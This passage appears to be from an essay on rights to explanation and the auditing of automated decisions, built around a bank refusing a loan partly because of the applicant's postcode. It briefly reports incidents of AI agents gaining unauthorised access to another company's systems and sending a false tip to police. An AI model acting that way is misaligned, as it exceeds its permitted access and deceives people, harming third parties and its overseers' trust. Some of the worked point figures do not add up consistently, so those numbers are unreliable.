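Rights to an explanation assume that someone can establish what the system did and why. In *Suspicious Minds* (Lawfare, November 2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that improving capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise these systems. They begin with incidents this year in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a police department.

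Their argument also shows a limit of individual rights. A court can order a company to explain the procedure it actually applied, but if neither the company nor an outside expert can find out what that procedure was, the court can judge only whether the explanation sounds adequate. Most of the incidents they describe did not begin with a decision about a customer, so there was no refused applicant to ask for an explanation. Developers, researchers and others had to investigate to discover these incidents.

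### What the applicant and the auditor would get

With Herman's method, the bank would start from the full calculation: 68 points, less 15 for the postcode, 3 for debts and 2 for a short credit history. The auditor would see all of it. The applicant's version would depend on the rule for shortening it. If the bank always reported the factor that took off the most points, it would have to mention her postcode. If it reported only factors that applicants could change without moving house, she would get the same letter as before.

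In a debate about whether the refusal followed the bank's policy, one model would defend the decision and another would attack it. If the attacker could rerun the application with a different postcode, it could win by reporting the score of 63. The applicant would learn the strongest argument against her refusal, and the auditor would have a result to check. If neither model could rerun the application, the attacker could only allege that the postcode mattered, and a judge who knew the bank's policy might not believe it.

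A letter written for a verifier would have to let its reader work out the decision. The original letter does not, because its reasons give 68 − 3 − 2 = 63, which is enough for a loan. The applicant could see from this sum that something was missing, but not what. An auditor could use the same check to find other letters whose reasons did not justify the decision, then rerun those applications to find the cause.

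The Court's requirements would oblige the bank to tell the applicant that it had used her postcode. The bank could explain the effect by adding that she would have scored 63 with a different one. The auditor found the same thing, so in this case one sentence could serve both the applicant and the auditor. She would probably like it less than the original letter, but she could use it to challenge the refusal.

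Nobody at the bank had intended the model to use postcodes, so the bank could write that sentence only if someone had tested the model. An auditor would still have to examine decisions that nobody contested. If the model raised scores in some postcodes and lowered them in others, people who got loans because of where they lived would have little reason to ask for an explanation.
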